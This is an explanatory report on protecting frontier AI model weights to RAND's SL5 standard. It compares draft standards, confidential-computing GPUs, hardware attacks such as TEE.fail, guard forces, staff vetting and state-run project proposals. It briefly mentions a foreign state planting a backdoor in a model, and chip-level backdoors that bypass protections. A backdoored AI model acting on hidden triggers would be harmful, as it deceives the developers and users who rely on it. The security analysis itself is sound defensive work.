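A site security manager usually inspects a government SCIF and assembles the paperwork, and a separate accrediting official decides whether to approve the room. The government also controls who builds it, because a spy on the crew could hide a microphone in a wall and an inspector might never find it. In the United States, the contractors must be American companies that use US citizens or other "U.S. persons", unless the accrediting official has arranged extra precautions. Only citizens who have passed a trustworthiness check may install the alarms.

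Under the draft standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. The same person could therefore run a site's security and certify that it is good enough. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, but don't answer. The company has an incentive to be lenient, because failing its own inspection would delay its most valuable project while its competitors carry on.

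An outside auditor would also need a standard to audit against. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the most widely used security standards and found that none was designed for AI training. It recommended adapting SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, as the SL5 draft does. NIST's own work on AI data center security was still at an early stage in July, when its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) appeared as an initial public draft with basic recommendations.

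The Task Force also hasn't decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding or whether less would be enough, or how strict the emissions rules for a Red Zone should be. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data-centre standards rarely recommend enough control of emissions outside classified settings, so ordinary practice offers little help. These decisions could affect cost a lot, because power cables and cooling pipes have to enter every rack, and the shielding can leak at each opening.

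### Can training span several sites?

Several sites can share the protected network, but each Weight Enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network link may directly join two enclaves. Traffic between the company's sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. If these devices fail, they shut the link, which protects secrecy but reduces availability. The draft doesn't specify how to provide backups.

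The single-site rule is a serious problem for distributed training, in which a company trains one model across several data centres. During training, the chips continually exchange gradients, the corrections they compute for the weights. A full set of gradients has one number for each weight, so sending one uncompressed set for a two-terabyte model under RAND's monthly limit would take 40 months, as long as leaking the weights.

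Any data too big for the outgoing limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that each site could run reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, and swap gradients with the others by courier once a day. That would give about 90 exchanges over three months, whereas conventional training exchanges gradients at every step, often many thousands of times in a run. They acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule or need very different methods.

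The courier would also be a new target. Under RAND's 2024 benchmark, full weights can leave the isolated network only inside tamper-resistant hardware, so the draft is more permissive if it allows a courier to drive an encrypted copy between cities. A thief who stole the drive would still need the key to decrypt it. Even so, armed guards may be more useful protecting the van on public roads than a windowless room with two locked doors.

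The Task Force has asked for evidence that long-distance links can be made safe from the best intelligence services, and it might relax the rule if someone provides it. Until then, the draft pushes companies towards putting all the chips for a training run in one place. This makes the weights easier to guard, but it also means an attacker with missiles would have only one site to hit.

### RAND's design for finished models

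RAND's August design avoids many of these difficulties because a secure inference data centre only runs finished models, so no researcher needs to experiment there. RAND designed it to protect the model's weights, its algorithms and the data that passes through when people use the model.

Engineers call the design's one-way links data diodes. One example is a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, which can't carry anything back. A user's question has to get in and the answer has to get out, so the facility presumably needs a separate one-way path for each, and a thief would be most interested in the outgoing one.

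RAND's design relies on formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs, for the protocols that connect the facility's separate parts. These proofs become much harder as a system grows, which helps explain why the design has as few features as possible, each built for one purpose, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

| | SL5 Task Force draft | RAND's secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
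| Main use | Developing, training and internally running models | Running finished models |
| Stated aims | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Connections | None to outside networks; encrypted links between the company's own sites | Limited, through one-way links |
| Software | Signed code in the Weight Enclave; freer experiments outside it | Fixed |
| Readiness | Goal of 2028 or 2029 | RAND considers it buildable now |

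RAND accepts that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They also couldn't replace the kind of site in the Task Force's draft, because diodes at an inference centre can't stop a spy from stealing the weights from the training centre that produced them.

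*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March 2026, gives more of the reasoning behind this kind of design. Comer and Young started with the losses they wanted to prevent and worked back to the building, rather than listing threats and adding a control for each. Their data centre is custom-built, with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site. Comer works at RAND, and the design closely resembles the August one, although the slides don't name it. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

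Comer and Young also accepted a service that responds slowly and is only intermittently available. That might suit an agency that wants a pile of documents analysed by morning, but it would suit emergency response much less well, so a centre for that purpose would need a different compromise. Having few people on site leaves a foreign intelligence service fewer employees to bribe, but broken machines may wait longer for repair.

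RAND's stated aims for its own design don't include availability, so a centre could meet all of them and still be easy to shut down. An attacker who cut its power would stop the service but wouldn't obtain any of the weights.

RAND says companies can build these centres today with proven technologies. Two years earlier, it thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. The two judgements are compatible because the new design gives up the open connections and changeable software that make an ordinary system so hard to defend. But RAND also urges companies and governments to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence rests on the record of the individual technologies, not on a working centre. Even when a diode works correctly, a mistake elsewhere can let the weights out in the direction the diode permits, and testers would need a prototype to check for such mistakes.

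## Can tamper-resistant hardware replace walls and guards?

In theory, tamper-resistant hardware could replace walls and guards, at least against theft. Companies can already encrypt weights in storage and as they cross a network, so the weak point is when a chip decrypts them for use. If the decrypted weights existed only inside chips that block access to them or erase them under attack, a thief who spent an hour alone with the racks would get only encrypted data. The developer could then rent space in an ordinary data centre instead of paying for a SCIF and armed guards.

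NVIDIA already sells chips with part of this protection, and *Confidential AI Solutions* markets them to AI labs that want to run their models on infrastructure they don't fully trust. But the protection is much stronger against hackers than against someone with tools and physical access to the server, which is the threat guards are there to stop.

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is useful only if it can convince a developer, who may be hundreds of miles away, that it really does keep data secret from the machine's operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this works on two generations of NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which many developers train and run their models. In outline:

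1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a key into the GPU, which gives the chip a permanent identity.
2. At start-up, the GPU checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries NVIDIA's digital signature. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset.
3. The GPU and the server's central processor (CPU), which needs a trusted environment of its own, agree on a temporary secret key. They use it to encrypt everything they send each other.
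4. The GPU produces signed evidence of what it is, which firmware it is running and how its operator has configured it. The developer's software checks this evidence, a step called remote attestation.
5. If the evidence passes, a key service releases the key that decrypts the model. The model stays encrypted until then, as NVIDIA explains in its guidance for developers, and the key goes straight into protected memory.
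6. When the job ends or the GPU resets, the hardware destroys the temporary keys.

The encryption changes with every message, so an eavesdropper can't replay an old message or tell when the same data is sent twice. Each message also carries a tag that reveals any alteration. The GPU closes the maintenance routes that technicians normally use to inspect a machine, including the debugging port, and turns off the performance counters that a spy might use to infer what it is computing.

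This is useful against a dishonest cloud administrator or a hacker who has taken over the server's operating system, because controlling the software around the chip doesn't let them simply read the weights out of memory. RAND wanted companies to adopt the technique at SL4 as soon as it was available, on three conditions. The environment had to resist physical attack, keep the decryption key inside itself, and run only audited, signed code that could output nothing except the model's answers. In 2024, GPU products didn't meet the condition on physical attack.

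### RAND's sealed module

At SL5, RAND lets companies keep weights in tamper-resistant hardware instead of on an isolated network. It calls this option "storage alternative B".

The idea comes from hardware security modules, which organisations use to guard their most valuable cryptographic keys. A module signs or decrypts data with a key on request but doesn't reveal the key. RAND proposed a version that holds an entire model. In ordinary confidential computing, the weights can be stored encrypted on a normal disk while the chip protects the key. In alternative B, the weights exist only inside the module.

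The module would only answer questions and allow some fine-tuning (further training to adjust a finished model). Nobody, including the chief executive, could order it to output the weights, and the hardware itself would enforce this rather than relying only on checks of signed software. The limits on fine-tuning matter because every reply reveals a little about the weights. An engineer who could choose any loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, could design one whose results gradually revealed the weights. RAND therefore wanted the interface narrow enough that the replies to all the requests a module could expect in its lifetime wouldn't reveal enough to copy them.

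A tamper-proof enclosure would surround all this. RAND specified "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. That standard has only four levels, so the reference must be a mistake, and it's unclear how strong an enclosure RAND had in mind. RAND also warned that meeting the standard might not be enough and advised companies to consult national security agencies.

RAND judged this approach "far more robust" than its other approaches. It gives attackers much less to target, and no group of insiders, however senior, can access the weights except through the few permitted functions. It also protects better against physical attack and depends less on people following the rules every day. RAND had a precedent in root certificate authorities, the organisations whose keys are ultimately used to verify the identity of websites. They have to use extremely sensitive keys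 to provide a service on a huge scale.

But those keys are tiny. A root key takes up a few kilobytes at most, and a two-terabyte model is around a billion times larger. The model has to be spread over many chips that exchange data constantly, and a popular service needs many copies of it. RAND knew of no implementation in 2024 and left several design questions open:

- how much freedom users should have to change the model's internal structure or its training
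- whether one module may copy its weights to another, which a company would want when demand rises suddenly
- whether and how chips should synchronise weights during training
- how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the module's answers or from gradients

The first three are trade-offs between security and usefulness. If a module can send its weights to another module, an attacker will try to steal the weights by impersonating the receiving module.

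Even a perfect module wouldn't stop people from misusing the model through its permitted functions. It also wouldn't remove the need for a conventional secure site, because RAND still expected training to happen on an isolated network. Staff would have to load the finished weights into the module at that site before the module leaves.

RAND's rules suggest it thought the module could replace only some physical security. The weekly inspections and the 50 GB monthly cap apply to isolated networks, so a site that used only modules could do without them. It would still need armed guards, a ban on working alone and protection equivalent to TS/SCI, and it would have to keep the module inside the guarded, restricted space that SL4 requires.

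### What the draft standard asks of AI chips

Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues turned much of the same goal into requirements for accelerators, the specialised chips (including GPUs) that do the computing in a Weight Enclave. They assume that an attacker may already control the host, the ordinary computer the accelerator is attached to. The accelerator must control which parts of its memory the host can read, and the host must have no way to override this. Data should arrive encrypted, become readable only inside the accelerator, and leave encrypted.

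Links between accelerators need encryption too, since large models run on many chips at once. Before they exchange data, the chips must check each other's identity without relying on the host. Tamper protection must cover the computing cores and memory as well as the small component that stores the keys, because the weights are readable wherever the chip is working on them. The draft lets each company choose a mechanism based on its assessment of the threat, but suggests that a chip might erase its sensitive data when it detects tampering.

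NVIDIA's products have come closer to some of these demands than to others. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two generations. The older, Hopper, left traffic between GPUs unencrypted when eight worked together, while Blackwell encrypted it. NVIDIA announced the next generation, Rubin, in January 2026, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every link in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says that manufacturers are now shipping systems based on Rubin.

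| Demand in the SL5 draft | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that the host can't read, under the accelerator's own control | Protected from the host, but reliant on the CPU's trusted environment | GPUs and CPUs share one security domain |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Among up to eight GPUs | Across a rack of 72 GPUs |
| Protection against physical tampering | "Basic" attacks only | NVIDIA's product page doesn't mention physical attacks |

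A shared security domain is convenient for customers, but it suggests that they still have to trust the CPUs, whereas the draft calls for an accelerator whose security doesn't depend on them. A rack is also small compared with a training cluster, which may have more than a thousand racks. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, NVIDIA said it is a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single trusted system, and presented its approach to systems with several nodes.

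Thiergart and colleagues also point out that encryption doesn't stop a compromised host from sending a chip a long series of individually authorised operations that together leak the weights. Code that reads out one weight looks harmless, but running it billions of times could expose the whole model. One remedy, from a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, is for the firmware to check that operations arrive in an approved order. Another is to allow only a few large blocks of code that the company has checked individually and in combination. The draft leaves open whether either would be practical for training or for research into how a model works.

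The draft calls for companies to negotiate with chip makers early, because nobody can add these features once a design has gone to the factory. It lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. Rubin's progress on link encryption is encouraging, but encrypting I/O and resisting attacks by a well-equipped laboratory are very different engineering problems.

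### Attacks with a soldering iron's budget

The draft's claim that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is slightly too broad. NVIDIA's 2025 paper counts "basic" physical attacks as in scope. For example, a device attached to the connections between chips, including those to memory, shouldn't be able to leak data or code. The paper excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks, along with attempts to make the system unavailable.

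Two months later, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) broke the security of CPUs on which this promise partly depends. The attack defeated the encryption that protects data travelling between a server's CPU and its memory, and recovered secret keys. The earlier WireTap and Battering RAM attacks had worked only on an older type of memory, but this one worked on the latest trusted execution environments from both Intel and AMD. According to CyberInsider, the equipment cost less than $1,000. That is within the budget RAND assigns to an OC1 amateur, although few amateurs would have the skill.

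The researchers could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking into an NVIDIA chip, because the attestation relied on the CPU's trusted environment, SecurityWeek reported.

Intel's notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), promises no fix and restates the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which The Hacker News (2025) described as likely to be expensive. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

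The vendors' position is reasonable for most customers. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company worries about hackers and curious administrators, and can leave physical security to that company. At SL5, the same position means that the CPU makers rely on someone else to keep attackers away from the hardware. If a university team could defeat these products with $1,000, a developer can hardly assume that they would resist an operation with a $1 billion budget.

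Guards would help against this attack because it requires physical access to a server. But attestation shows what a machine is without showing which building it is in, so if an attacker can forge an attestation, a key service may release a model to an impostor machine far from the guarded site. A developer therefore needs an independent way to confirm that its keys go only to machines it has installed and watched, which makes the secure building part of the hardware's defence.

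The GPUs themselves may also have weaknesses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it worked before they could test whether data stayed protected on different routes between CPU and GPU, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA. IAPS had already judged that AI hardware was probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's power use or emissions. When outsiders can barely study a design, their not having broken some part of it is weak evidence that the part is secure.

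The market is moving towards putting weights in buildings that the developer doesn't control. NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The service lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers belonging to cloud providers and other companies. The developer operates and verifies the environment, so it doesn't have to trust the provider. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected system, so performance is no longer much of a reason to leave weights unprotected.

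This is safer than giving a cloud company readable weights. But the provider's employees, whom the developer has decided not to trust, still have physical access to the servers. The arrangement might suit a company aiming for SL3, but it would be a poor basis for SL5 unless the provider's building had its own SL5 guards and procedures.

Developers also use chips from several makers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, noted that Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon, Google and NVIDIA chips, and that Google's TPU chips didn't yet support confidential computing. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they can target the least protected chip that holds one.

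### What the guards would still be for

Tamper-resistant hardware available in late 2026 can take over some of the work of protecting weights, but little of what guards do. It mostly blocks software attacks, whereas guards mainly keep people from opening the servers.

A working version of RAND's module would do more to reduce the need for walls and guards. If leading intelligence services had tried and failed to open one in their own laboratories, a site that only ran finished models could reasonably make do with locked doors, alarms and perhaps unarmed staff. The site would still have to prevent the theft of whole modules, because a thief might be able to query the model without extracting its weights, unless the module required outside authorization to start. RAND doesn't propose lighter guarding in exchange for better hardware, and Thiergart and colleagues describe physical security as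 the foundation of every other SL5 protection.

Insiders would remain a problem even with perfect modules. Some staff at the training site would still work directly with the weights. Other employees would approve and sign the code that the chips accept, and a spy among them could try to get a malicious program approved. The chips also accept any firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. The people who control the chip company's signing keys therefore become as important as the developer's own staff, but they work outside the data centre, where its guards can't watch them.

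Supply chains may be even harder to secure. According to the draft standard, someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Such a backdoor can do more damage if the developer relies on the chip instead of the building for security. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and to inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. The tests would check that memory isolation and attestation work as specified, but a competent saboteur would make sure a doctored chip passed them. The US government has a Trusted Foundry programme for making sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only if they are government contractors.

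Secure hardware offers no protection against destruction, and it may make things worse. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model and acknowledge that a hostile operator can cut a GPU's power or network connection. If a chip erases its contents when it detects tampering, a saboteur can easily destroy them by setting off the sensors on purpose. RAND's SL5 rules also forbid any backup method for recovering a lost key, so the owner can't recover the data if the key is lost.

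Sealed modules would, however, make it safer to keep spare copies of the weights in several cities, because a thief couldn't extract them from the modules. Bombing the main site would then destroy the chips there but not the model.

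## Must the guards be soldiers?

The guards probably don't need to be soldiers if the aim is to prevent theft. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes armed guards, and in the United States armed civilians already protect nuclear reactors and even some nuclear warheads. Soldiers would help most against a foreign army, but a small garrison couldn't hold one off for long. SL5 does seem to require government help, mainly from investigators, intelligence agencies and lawmakers.

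### Armed break-ins and military takeovers

Two of the 38 attack vectors in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* could justify posting soldiers at a data centre: an armed break-in and a military takeover. The table gives RAND's feasibility scores for these two and for three quieter attacks. Scores range from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (over 80%).

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
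|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Defeating electronic locks, alarms or cameras | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a device elsewhere, such as a laptop in an employee's home | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The quieter attacks score higher for both OC4 and OC5, so even a state that could send commandos would usually do better to hack a lock or plant an employee.

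RAND describes an armed break-in as the work of trained agents who may drug the guards or use violence. It costs much more than an ordinary burglary and is riskier for the state behind it. Police might catch the agents, whose training and equipment would help investigators work out who sent them.

RAND's example is a much cruder attack. In 2007, robbers broke into a Chicago data centre, incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The robbers were probably ordinary criminals who wanted hardware to sell. The case shows that a data centre needs more than one guard, but it is little evidence that it needs troops.

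RAND thinks a military takeover of a data centre is "not too difficult" for a state, because its soldiers train for much harder targets. Yet it gives even OC5 attackers a score of only 2, or a 20–40% chance. The scores cover willingness as well as ability, and RAND expects a takeover to have enormous consequences for the attacker and provoke significant retaliation. The low score therefore seems to reflect the likely response of the victim's government more than anything at the site.

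Under RAND's usual rule, a score of 2 for OC5 means the SL5 benchmark should include a measure against takeovers. The only obvious candidate is the armed guards, who couldn't stop an army. RAND doesn't explain this gap, but its definition of SL5 allows for it, since the system has to stop only "most" top-priority operations. In effect, RAND relies on the threat of retaliation to prevent takeovers.

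That is reasonable as long as no state would go to war over a model. RAND warned that foreign militaries might attack frontier models if the models became important enough to national security. It did not include military takeover among the seven attack vectors it marked as likely to change very rapidly. Although a state's ability to seize a building may change slowly, the state could become willing to do so within days if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

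Neither of RAND's examples of a takeover suggests that military guards would have helped. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Any soldiers already guarding those buildings would have answered to the generals who staged the coup. Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had military guards from the National Guard, but Russian troops captured it after a firefight in March 2022.

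A data centre has one advantage over a nuclear plant, because its owner can make the weights unreadable within moments. If the weights are encrypted in storage, staff can destroy the key and cut the power, leaving the invaders with data they cannot read. Guards would need to delay the attackers only long enough for someone to do this. The company would also lose access to the weights unless it had another copy elsewhere, and the invaders would still capture the chips. But even a modest guard force might prevent the theft of weights during an invasion it could not defeat.

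### Who guards nuclear sites?

Nuclear sites are a useful comparison because the United States has spent decades deciding how much of their defence to leave to civilians. How much it leaves to them depends largely on who runs the site.

| What needs protecting | Who guards it |
|---|---|
| Commercial nuclear power plants | Private armed guards |
| Government plants that make or dismantle weapons | Contractors' armed guards with limited federal powers |
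| Warheads on the road between sites | Armed federal agents, who are civilians |
| Missile fields and submarine bases | Military personnel |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US power reactors, tells operators what kind of attack their guards must be able to defeat, known as the design basis threat. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and help from an insider. The commission keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. It requires at least ten armed responders on hand at each plant at all times, and it tests them with mock assaults at least once every three years.

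This is close to what RAND means by an armed break-in, and private guards are expected to defeat the attackers. RAND's phrase "multiple armed guards" could mean as few as two people with pistols. A design basis threat for AI data centres would let companies work out how many guards they need and give inspectors a standard to test against.

Such a force would be cheap by the standards of the industry. Keeping ten posts staffed all week takes at least 42 guards:

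10 posts × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours per guard = 42 guards

If each guard cost $150,000 a year, the total would be $6.3 million, before allowing for holidays, training and supervisors. SL5 data centres might cost tens of billions of dollars to build, so money is not a good reason to choose soldiers over civilians or to skimp on either.

The private guards' duty has a legal limit. Under a 1967 rule, 10 CFR 50.13, an operator doesn't have to design a nuclear plant to withstand attacks by "an enemy of the United States". The rule followed a dispute over a planned reactor in Florida, where an objector wanted the regulator to consider the risk of an attack from Cuba. The regulator replied that defending the country was the job of the armed forces, and that no one could reasonably expect a power company to do it. A federal court upheld the rule in 1968.

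Guards at nuclear weapons plants are usually civilians too. They work for contractors, but federal law lets them carry firearms and make certain arrests. They protect some of the country's most dangerous material, including complete warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble nuclear weapons and take them apart.

The best-known failure of this system happened at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee in July 2012. Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the building that stores the country's highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans and splashed blood on its walls before guards stopped them. The Energy Department's inspector general found that guards responded poorly to the alarms and that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months.

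Security at Y-12 failed because equipment was neglected and guards were used to false alarms, even though the site had plenty of firepower. Soldiers can make the same kind of mistake. In 2007, US Air Force personnel accidentally loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. An SL5 site depends on people responding to an alarm within minutes, so regular tests and working cameras may matter more than whether the guards are soldiers.

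Military personnel mostly guard weapons that the military itself operates, such as missiles in silos. By that logic, soldiers would be a natural choice to guard a data centre that ran models for the armed forces on a military base, but an odd choice for a company's own building.

### Between a burglary and an invasion

Under the nuclear rules, the operator stops intruders and the state deals with armies. The state can also send reinforcements. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several governors temporarily sent National Guard troops to nuclear plants. An AI company could arrange similar help with the authorities in advance, so that soldiers would come in a crisis but would not guard the site every day.

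SL5 doesn't fit this division neatly. A nuclear operator doesn't have to plan for attacks by an enemy state, but SL5 is defined as security against such a state's most important operations. The company has to stop the state's hackers, spies and perhaps its raiders, even though it can't stop its army.

The hard case is a large raid. Fifty commandos, for example, could probably overwhelm ten guards and might be gone before any army could respond. RAND gives OC5 attackers a 60–80% chance of success in an armed break-in at an ordinary technology company (a score of 4), but it doesn't estimate how much SL5's guards would reduce this. Neither RAND nor the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets a size of raid beyond which the state should take over.

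Raiders would still need to get out with the weights. Inside an SL5 facility, they would find encrypted storage, no network connection to the outside world and terabytes of data to copy or carry. Their sponsor would also have carried out an armed attack on American soil, perhaps without getting the weights. A commando raid is therefore a poor way to steal a model, though it is better suited to sabotage.

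A company may need new legal powers to arm its guards as heavily as a nuclear plant's. US law allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to authorise guards at sites it regulates to use machine guns and other weapons that state or federal law would otherwise forbid. AI data centres don't fall under that law. Congress could extend similar powers to their civilian guards, or the government could use civilian contractors with federal authority, as it does at weapons plants.

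### Help that only a government can give

A company can hire guards on the open market, but much of the help that SL5 seems to need is the kind an intelligence service provides, which a company can't buy.

Vetting is the clearest example. Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each higher tier. People in the bottom tier get basic checks, while investigators interview candidates for the top two tiers and their references, and verify what they hear. The people closest to the weights also accept intensive monitoring and some restrictions after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but they doubt that it's enough. They list as an open question whether companies need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal authority to vet people well enough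 for SL5.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two approaches. In a formal partnership, government investigators would vet the staff and decide whom to clear, which the Task Force considers the strongest option. Companies could instead use the five-tier system without waiting for the government, though it would work much better if agencies shared what they knew, because a private employer can't check whether a candidate's name appears in an intelligence file.

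The private version also screens people less often than RAND recommended for SL3, two levels lower. The SL5 Task Force would rescreen the top tier every 13 months, while RAND called for extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Close monitoring between checks may make up for some of the difference.

Some of the obstacles are legal. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether companies can monitor staff closely enough under privacy laws in California, where several leading AI companies are based, and in Illinois, which has strict rules on biometric data such as fingerprints. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving lie-detector tests. Using soldiers as guards would not remove these legal limits. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the plan published by the Institute for Progress, Nevo suggests updating the law and creating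 exceptions to employment rules, citing nuclear regulation as a precedent.

Government vetting would bring its own problems. According to AI Frontiers, a standard background check can take months or years. The Task Force wants companies to be able to put SL5 in place within six months, so they would have to start vetting people long before they knew whether they needed to. By one measure AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. The United States rarely gives clearances to non-citizens, and many who are citizens might wait a long time for approval. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard.

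Clearances don't guarantee loyalty either. The spies Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen had them, as did Edward Snowden, who leaked a huge collection of National Security Agency (NSA) documents in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that trusted insiders could be a threat. It began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and monitoring staff for unusual behaviour. A company can copy those measures without government help.

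Threat intelligence is harder to replace. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that learns only from published cases will therefore prepare for attacks that failed or that someone eventually noticed. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to collect information on threats to AI systems, send companies regular and emergency warnings, and speed up security clearances so that key staff can read those warnings.

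Counterintelligence officers could also investigate suspected spies, which a company's security team has little power to do. RAND's SL4 rules include instructions for employees on how to contact someone outside the company, such as the FBI, about suspicious access, in case a senior executive is involved. An on-site guard, military or civilian, would probably be the wrong person to handle such a report.

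Companies need technical help too. The US government has been reluctant to share some of its technology for protecting hardware from tampering, and Nevo wants it to license or release more. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether commercial encryption devices are good enough for links between an SL5 company's sites, or whether companies need devices that the NSA approves for classified information.

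Nevo also proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems four times a year as an exercise. Private testers can't legally or practically imitate everything a hostile intelligence service would do. The agencies would use secret software flaws, break into buildings, trick employees and log in with real staff accounts. These exercises would be similar to the mock assaults on nuclear plants, but they would test far more than the guards.

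Nevo's argument for public funding is that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a security failure. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits might not suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't. These are good reasons for government support or regulation, but they apply to software and vetting at least as much as to guards.

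### Proposals for a state-run project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies were badly unprepared for Chinese espionage. He called for data centres as secure as the best-protected military bases, with physical fortifications, cleared staff and an on-site response team. He also wanted researchers to work in SCIFs, the secure rooms used for handling classified information. He thought companies couldn't achieve this alone, and expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a joint venture with the leading companies.

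Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, reached a similar view of the danger in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), after talking to people with backgrounds in intelligence and special forces. It warned that existing data centres were highly vulnerable to spies and saboteurs, and that some might be impossible to upgrade later. It wanted any government-backed project to plan security before construction began.

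AI Frontiers compared such a project, with armed guards at the doors of its fortress-like data centres, to Los Alamos, the secret town where scientists designed the atomic bomb. Los Alamos is a poor argument for military guards now. Military police guarded it during the war, but civilian contractors guard it today, even though the laboratory still designs nuclear weapons.

Nevo wants public-private partnerships to operate government-owned data centres, "similar to DOE national laboratories". If the government also copied how those laboratories are guarded, the guards would be contractors with federal authority. Nevo also wants the Defense Department involved in physical security. It could plan and test the defences and provide reinforcements.

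His plan is also much more gradual than a new Manhattan Project. The White House would coordinate agencies over two to three years to develop the tools for SL5, without requiring companies to use them immediately. The government would first study whether existing sites could be upgraded, then build small pilot centres that run finished models but don't train large new ones from scratch, and only then build full-scale facilities. In an emergency, a pilot centre could also secure a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Nevo says each measure would be worth taking even if the rest of the plan never happened.

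Aschenbrenner and Nevo disagree mainly about how many people should be subject to this level of security. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect research ideas as well as weights, and nearly everyone who does the research knows such ideas. Nevo told AI Frontiers that putting a whole organisation in a SCIF was "very, very far from what's actually being suggested", because most staff don't need to read the best model's weights directly. He expected the strictest rules to affect only small groups.

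The Task Force's draft is somewhere in between. It covers research and software as well as models, so it would affect more people than Nevo suggests, but they would mostly notice the locked doors and the ban on phones. Soldiers couldn't prevent employees from remembering research ideas and sharing them outside.

A state-run project wouldn't automatically need SL5 either. Nevo thinks one would need it only if it were so important that the country had to keep out rival states' top-priority operations. AI Frontiers at first reported that he thought any Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5, and then published a correction.

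### Talent, secrecy and power

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, warned that engineers who were told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. AI engineers today can choose among several rich companies in several countries, while physicists who wanted to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War had few other employers. If strict security drove away the best researchers, a project could lose its lead even if nothing were stolen.

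Ball's objection applies much more to remote sites and harsh working conditions than to the guards. Engineers might not care who employs the guard at a city office, but many would mind giving up their phones, waiting a year for a clearance or leaving their foreign colleagues behind.

Secrecy would also make a project harder to supervise. An engineer at a private company can resign and publicly criticise how it tests its models, though contracts may limit what they can say. If the same work were classified, revealing it could be a crime. Journalists, outside researchers and most members of Congress would know less about what the models could do and how safely the project was running them.

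In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worried most that merging the leading efforts into one would leave too much power in too few hands. They also argued that it wasn't clear whether the merged project would be more secure, because there would be fewer sites to protect but rivals would have more reason to attack them. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman likewise warned in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a national race to superintelligence could undermine democracy at home.

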